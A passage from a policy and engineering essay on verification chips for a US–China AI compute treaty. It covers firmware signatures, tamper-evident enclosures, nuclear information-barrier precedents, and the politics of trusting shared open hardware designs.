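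Updates can repair some of the damage. ROM_EXT handles ownership commands, and the draft specification already describes separate storage for post-quantum signatures, which are too large for the ECDSA signature space. New firmware could also create a post-quantum attestation key. But once ECDSA signatures could be forged, an old ECDSA certificate couldn't authenticate the new key, so the states would have to certify it in person. If they had divided the ROM_EXT keys as described above, B could also forge A's signature and approve new code alone.

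A treaty chip would be safer if its ROM required firmware to carry both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures. These post-quantum schemes are based on different mathematics, so the chip would still be protected if either one failed. ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, while SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. OpenTitan's second generation combines ML-DSA with ECDSA, so if ECDSA failed, its firmware check would depend on lattices alone.

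Alternatively, the chip could store the hash of one approved ROM_EXT and refuse to run any other. An attacker would then have to break the hash function, but the states could never fix a bug in that ROM_EXT.

### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

Secure signatures are of little use if the Prover can open the device and read its key. An enclosure can respond to such tampering in several ways.

| | Tamper-evident | PUF in the enclosure wall | Tamper-responsive |
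|---|---|---|---|
| When somebody opens it | It shows marks that inspectors can find | The key changes, so the device can no longer sign | Sensors trigger the erasure of keys or disable the AI chip |
| Battery | Probably not needed | Not needed | Needed to keep the sensors on |
| Main weakness | A skilled attacker may hide the marks | Rebuilding the key can take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks | False alarms and complexity |

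Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, because a Prover that wants to appear compliant must avoid leaving marks. The device needs a tamper-responsive enclosure if it must keep enforcing limits on a state that openly abandons the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but lists tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties of a flexHEG.

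Even a weak seal can reveal cheating on a large scale. Suppose inspectors examine a random share *s* of all devices and recognise a fraction *d* of the opened ones they see. If the Prover has opened *m* devices, the chance of catching it is about

P = 1 − (1 − sd)ᵐ

If inspectors examine 3% of the devices and recognise only a tenth of the opened ones they examine, they have a 95% chance of catching a Prover that has opened 1,000. The chance falls to 0.3% if it has opened only one. If the Prover can open devices without leaving marks, inspectors will recognise none of them (*d* = 0) and inspections won't catch it. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated.

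Inspectors also need to know where every device is. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry, logs of when each device was switched off, and a trusted facility that destroys failed devices. The Prover would have to explain any long period without power.

The highest public benchmark for tamper-responsive enclosures is level 4 of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at this level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

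The lack of a publicly known break is weak evidence that these enclosures are secure, because an intelligence agency that broke one would keep it secret. The makers also publish little about how their enclosures work, so two states that had insisted on an open chip would have to put it in a closed enclosure or pay to design and test an open enclosure.

Certification doesn't guarantee that a device is secure. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. One expert told them that researchers had broken the security of every hardware security module they had been able to examine. However, breaking into an up-to-date iPhone has become much harder than it was in the mid-2010s.

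An AI chip is harder to enclose than a small security device because of its heat, which reaches 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 GPU. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure that also contains the cooling equipment needs openings for air or liquid, which an attacker might use. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, or a closed loop of coolant that transfers its heat at the wall.

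Every repair is also a chance to disguise tampering. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 GPUs, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 54 interruptions a day, though not all of them would require opening an enclosure. Instead of replacing broken GPUs, operators could seal spares inside each enclosure and leave the broken ones in place. This works better in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

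False alarms cost money if the enclosure destroys the GPU. If one enclosure in 10,000 gave a false alarm each year, an operator with a million GPUs at $30,000 each would lose 100 GPUs worth $3 million. A large operator could afford that, but a defect shared by a whole batch could destroy many more GPUs.

A small external monitor avoids most of these difficulties. A power meter built around an Earl Grey chip produces little heat, and technicians can replace it without opening the GPU. The meter's enclosure protects the key but not the cable being measured, so the Prover might supply some of the power by another route. Seals and cameras would have to cover the wiring too.

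### The attacker that commercial chips are built for

A commercial root of trust mainly protects its owner, who wants the chip to work, from outsiders such as thieves, remote hackers or somebody who alters a server during delivery. A treaty device has to resist attacks by its owner, and there is little public evidence that current chips can. Fraunhofer AISEC published no measurements from its tests of Earl Grey, and university researchers have defeated Intel and AMD enclaves through the memory bus.

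Petrie and Aarne compare attackers by the number of people they could employ. A company that cheats a domestic regulator can involve only a few trusted employees, because whistleblowers might expose it. Dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and if it helped design the device, it could have left a subtle weakness in the enclosure. A state that openly breaks its commitments could assign thousands. Baker and colleagues found that technology companies rarely pay more than $100,000 for a report of even the most serious hardware flaw, but a state might spend far more on a method that worked on every device.

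Security doesn't have to be perfect if it makes cheating not worthwhile. If every device has its own key, the Prover's laboratory has to repeat a physical attack on each one without leaving marks. A software flaw takes much less work to exploit, because the same attack can work on every device.

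## Whether rival states would accept a shared open design

Even if the engineering works, two rival governments may refuse to rely on the same chip. Officials on each side would have to advise their leaders to trust a device that the other side also helped choose, and they would base that advice only partly on laboratory results.

### The argument for acceptance

The case for a shared open chip has four premises and a conclusion.

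1. Both states can read the design.
2. Neither finds a backdoor in it.
3. The chips in the data centers match the design.
4. The private keys are safe.
5. Therefore both states believe the chips' reports.

Each premise has a technical part and a political part.

| Premise | What engineers can establish | What governments must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Both can read the design | Which parts are public | Whether to accept the parts that the foundry keeps secret |
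| Neither finds a backdoor | How thoroughly reviewers searched | Whether to reveal what their intelligence agencies found |
| The chips match | How many altered chips a sample would catch | Whose laboratory examines them, and in which country |
| The keys are safe | Whether the key ceremony followed its rules | Who certifies keys and who can veto an update |

The second premise is weaker than it looks because an agency that finds a flaw can either report it or save it for later use, and each state knows the other can do the same. If both finish their reviews and report nothing, the design may be free of flaws, or at least one state may be withholding a flaw it found.

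The conclusion doesn't require certainty, however. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a probability *q* that the Prover is cheating, and a probability *c* that a cheating Prover could make the device sign a false report. If the device otherwise works perfectly, the probability of cheating after a good report is

P = qc ÷ (qc + 1 − q)

With *q* at 20%, a good report reduces the suspicion to about 2.4% if *c* is 10%, but only to 11% if *c* is 50%. Even a device that the Verifier half trusts is therefore useful. But no test measures *c*, and the political argument over acceptance is largely about its value. Two advisers could read the same inspection results and one could put *c* at 5% and the other at 50%, depending on what they think the rival's spies can do.

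The Prover, by contrast, has to decide how much secret information it would risk for the agreement, because good reports do not reduce its fear of espionage.

### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades. An inspector could confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement reveals how the warhead is built. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host, who owns the warhead, needs assurance that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector needs assurance that it doesn't show green for every object, so each would prefer a device it had built alone.

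After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the device home and dismantle it, but the host wants to keep it because its memory may hold secrets. One compromise is to bring several identical devices, choose one at random for the measurement, and let the inspector take apart some of the unused ones.

A message can carry hidden information even when both states have agreed on what it should contain. In the late 1970s, American planners considered sensors that would show the Soviet Union how many missile silos were occupied without revealing which ones. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the scheme for authenticating the messages could carry hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. Simmons later showed that the American digital signature standard of the 1990s had a similar hidden channel. ECDSA, the signature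 scheme OpenTitan uses, works in much the same way.

ECDSA uses a fresh random number in every signature, so one message has a huge number of valid signatures. A Trojan could try about 256 random numbers and choose a signature whose last eight bits match eight bits of a secret. If the device reported every five seconds, it could leak a 256-bit key in 32 reports, or less than three minutes. Leaking a terabyte of model weights this way would take more than 150,000 years. A Prover would therefore have to worry more about its keys than its weights, and might insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

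Governments have built several information barriers. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov later built AVNG with American help. The device checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount.

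The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, is closer to the idea of a shared open design. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire them. Their engineers therefore had to design an information barrier together without discussing how a warhead works. They kept the device simple so that both sides could understand every part. In a mock inspection in Norway in June 2009, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, so that each side could experience the other's concerns. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. But Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to plant a backdoor.

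*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes a different way to earn trust. Its prototype radiation detector uses the 6502, a 1975 processor that also powered the Apple II. The processor's designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to hide a backdoor for that purpose. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, all large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope. The prototype measured gamma rays and compared the result with a stored template from a reference object.

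| Device | Builder | Test | Used under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVNG | Russian laboratory with American help | Plutonium, 2009 | No |
| UK–Norway information barrier | Both countries together | Mock inspection, 2009 | No |
| Detector with a 6502 | Kütt and Glaser | Laboratory prototype | No |

No treaty has used such a device in the more than fifteen years since the 2009 tests, but that doesn't mean governments examined the devices and rejected them. The major treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and none required inspectors to prove that an object was a real warhead. Where treaties did call for radiation measurements, rivals accepted them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used neutron detectors to check whether a canister held a banned Soviet missile or a permitted one. The instruments were simple, and the host could examine them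 first.

The argument from age only partly applies to AI. A 6502 would struggle with modern cryptographic signatures, so it couldn't replace a root of trust. Two states could instead buy ordinary chips made before anyone proposed the treaty, though they would still need to check that the chips weren't recent fakes. A purpose-built verification chip lacks the advantage of age, because everyone involved in making it knows what it is for.

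### Public numbers that nobody trusted

Cryptography offers a test of whether publication alone produces trust. Many websites and devices use elliptic curves that the US government standardised in 2000. A curve of this kind has the equation

y² = x³ − 3x + b

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The standard derives *b* from a hash of a published number called a seed. Anybody can repeat the calculation, which shows that the designers did not choose *b* directly.

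If the National Security Agency (NSA) had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a billion, though, it could have tried about a billion seeds and published one that gave a weak curve. The agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Every number was public and outsiders found no flaw, yet suspicion lasted for a quarter of a century. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of about $12,000 for finding the seeds' origin. People searched for a joke phrase because an NSA employee had recalled that one was used.

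Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an internal AI model worked out in less than half an hour that the curves' seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. A backdoor is now much less plausible, since the NSA seems to have used the generator's output instead of searching for special seeds.

The suspicion was probably right in another case, that of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government standardised in 2006. It used two unexplained public constants, and researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose them could also know a secret relation between them and use it to predict the output. Publication had let outsiders find the possible backdoor, but the standards institute did not withdraw the generator until 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had strengthened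 the suspicion that the NSA had put it there.

Both cases suggest that a treaty chip should come with a record of how its designers chose every constant. If a constant has to be random, each state could first publish the hash of a secret number, and then both could reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither could steer the result, because the hashes would prevent either state from changing its number after seeing the other's. Cryptographic constants are easier to justify than other design choices. An RTL design contains thousands of those, such as the layout of a memory or the order of two checks, and engineers can't explain them all this way.

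The Anthropic result is somewhat awkward for a treaty because the reassurance came from an American company's model, and came 26 years late. It persuaded people because others could repeat the calculation. A finding about a treaty chip would also need to be repeatable by others, whoever made the finding.

### How governments treat each other's chips

In the closest recent test of trust in hardware, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. The summons came only weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

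Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding any. Reber wrote that hackers would look for a built-in kill switch and that the chips would become less secure for everyone. Nvidia published no design that Chinese engineers could check, so the credibility of its denial depended on the company's reputation.

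China had some reason to worry, because two months earlier Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require that, within 180 days, exported AI chips have a way to verify their location. It would also have officials study other features, such as tamper resistance and the ability to slow a chip down. The bill's supporters reply that it would not collect users' data and would bar features that could disable a chip without due process. CSIS worries more about how customers would react. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the US government would have had a key, and warns that buyers may turn to suppliers they consider more neutral.

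A flexHEG would have many of the features that alarmed the Chinese regulators. It would report on the chip's activity to a foreign government and, in one version, could permanently disable the chip. Supporters can point out that both states would install the devices and could read the design, whereas the H20 dispute concerned a closed product that one side controlled.

A January 2026 US rule raised similar fears about shipping by requiring certain AI chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that the rule heightened Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors, and that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it considers insecure. An American official could describe the stop as a routine check, but neither side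 can prove its point without a published design and a jointly examined sample.

It is hard to know how much of China's distrust of foreign chips is about security, because a government that wants to promote its own industry has a reason to distrust them whatever its engineers find. By May, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its commentary. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw few Chinese orders and said this was because China was building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

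Britain's experience with Huawei shows what can happen when a government can read a foreign supplier's source code. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment, including its code. By 2018, the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance about the equipment's security, partly because reviewers could not confirm that the code they read matched the software in the equipment. Officials blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. Britain nevertheless decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make the equipment harder to assess.

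For a decade, code review helped a government use equipment it did not fully trust. The arrangement ended after a third party changed the supply chain. A treaty chip would need reproducible software and a protected supply of parts, and even these might fail if the two states' wider relationship broke down.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States held several rounds of talks on AI this year. In May, their leaders agreed in Beijing to resume government talks that had stalled after one meeting in 2024. In September, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

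Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI alert channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal they brought to the September talks.

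After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the US and China described the outcome differently. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

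None of these accounts mentions a limit on computing, an inspection or a verification device. The reported promise about military decisions would also be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI weapons to remain politically difficult even with the best tools. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which requires much less trust than a shared chip would.

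MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that talks between the two countries should be a regular exchange of technical practices, with no bargaining and no binding treaty. Each side would adopt safety measures because it considered them useful, not in return for promises from the other. This kind of exchange needs no verification chip. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They say limits on releasing models might be added to the agenda later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

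Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. If talks moved in that direction, each side would soon ask how it could check that the other was complying.

Harack and colleagues think better verification can change what is politically possible. They note that new methods for checking missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. They estimate that five years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that there is no political will for its proposal yet, but recommends having the measures ready in case that changes. The agreement would begin with inspectors who have physical access to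 the chips, and would support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. Devices on the chips would come later and reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

The nuclear record partly supports both views. Missile inspectors had usable methods when leaders wanted a treaty, but no treaty has used information barriers. Building a verification chip early would probably shorten any negotiations, but there is little evidence that it would lead states to begin them.

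A small joint project might be possible before then. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those. Reviewing a published root of trust would fit that description, since both sides can already download it. Who each side sends would matter. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

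### Who controls the open projects

A Chinese reviewer of OpenTitan would notice that Google started the project, a British nonprofit hosts it and a Taiwanese company makes the chip. CHERI's early funding came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. This doesn't prove that the designs contain a backdoor, but the reviewer would probably be suspicious, remembering that the US National Security Agency supplied the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves used in cryptography.

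The licences offer some protection. OpenTitan's licence lets anyone copy, change and manufacture the design without permission. Two states could therefore freeze one version and move it to a repository they ran together, where Google could not withdraw or alter it. They would then have to find and fix later flaws themselves or check every improvement they took from the original project.

RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set that OpenTitan, Keystone and CHERIoT use, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after members worried about possible trade restrictions. Its members include large American and Chinese companies, so engineers from both countries already negotiate technical standards through it. That experience is useful, although an instruction set standard is less sensitive than a device inside a rival's data center.

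In October 2023, some American lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V. They argued that China was using the open standard to escape its dependence on Western chip designs, with American engineers' help. In 2024, the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks.

Opponents of restrictions reply that China already has the specification and could continue alone. American companies would then lose their influence over the standard, and the two countries might end up with incompatible versions. A split would make verification harder because software tools, proofs and reviewers' experience would no longer carry over between the two sides. A ban might also make joint review of a treaty chip illegal unless the government granted an exception.

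China also has its own open designs. The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, a fast RISC-V processor with public RTL. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built Penglai, an open enclave system that resembles Keystone but can run thousands of enclaves on one machine. They described Penglai in 2021 at a leading American conference on operating systems, where reviewers from many countries assessed it.

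The two states could combine parts from both countries rather than start from an American design. They could also choose one country's design and let the other search it first. American reviewers would presumably be as suspicious of a Chinese root of trust as Chinese reviewers would be of Google's. But there seems to be no Chinese counterpart to OpenTitan with the same public record of testing and production, so a mixed design would start further from a finished product.

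Open licences don't cover everything the project would need. In May 2025, the United States abruptly restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later. A similar restriction could stop a joint project partway through if it depended on Synopsys or Cadence software. Fully open tools would reduce this risk, with some loss of performance.

### Three ways to make the chip

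| Arrangement | Main attraction | Main political difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides understand every part | Engineers may reveal their own methods |
| Separate national versions | Each state has a chip it trusts | Each must accept the other's chip nearby |
| Neutral manufacture | One chip for everybody | Finding a factory that both consider neutral |

In a joint design, engineers from both states would write the specification and the RTL together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier. Each side would understand why the other wanted a particular feature. Intelligence agencies would be the hardest participants to satisfy. An agency that knows a new way to attack chips would not want to explain why it objects to a particular circuit, because the explanation would reveal the method. The agreement could let each state reject a few circuits without giving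 a reason. This would protect secrets, but a state could also use it to delay the treaty.

Rival states would need to cooperate less if each made its own version of the chip and the Verifier compared the results. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can already make chips at 28 and 40 nanometres, so China would not depend on Taiwan for a simple verification chip. The two versions might also need different cryptography, because China has its own national standards for signatures, hashing and encryption (SM2, SM3 and SM4), while Earl Grey has circuits for the American equivalents. Each version could use its own country's standards, provided the other side could check its signatures in software.

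A state would have to let its rival's chip process its records, which would be politically difficult. The H20 dispute suggests that this would be unpopular in Beijing, and the US Congress seems very unlikely to welcome a Chinese chip in an American data center. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose may be easier for politicians to defend because it has no processor that both sides have to trust.

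Neutral manufacture would be hard to arrange. Most of the world's contract chipmaking is done in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, or in countries allied with the United States. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as politically encumbered, but Beijing might not consider any of these countries neutral. Singapore has factories that make chips at 40 nanometres and below, but American and Taiwanese companies own the main ones.

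Buying equipment from a neutral country has also failed to guarantee its security in the past. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments during and after the Cold War, and the buyers relied on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company and rigged machines so that they could read customers' messages. Journalists published the full story only in 2020.

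If observers from both states could watch production, the factory's nationality would matter less. The owner would have to admit them, and its government would have to promise not to interfere. Harack and colleagues discuss a related idea, a neutral data center that both sides have verified and that runs sensitive checks without revealing the data. This would concentrate the political problem in one building, which inspectors could examine fully before it ran any calculations. But each state would have to send the data center information it would rather keep at home, so its leaders would need to trust the site as well as the chip.
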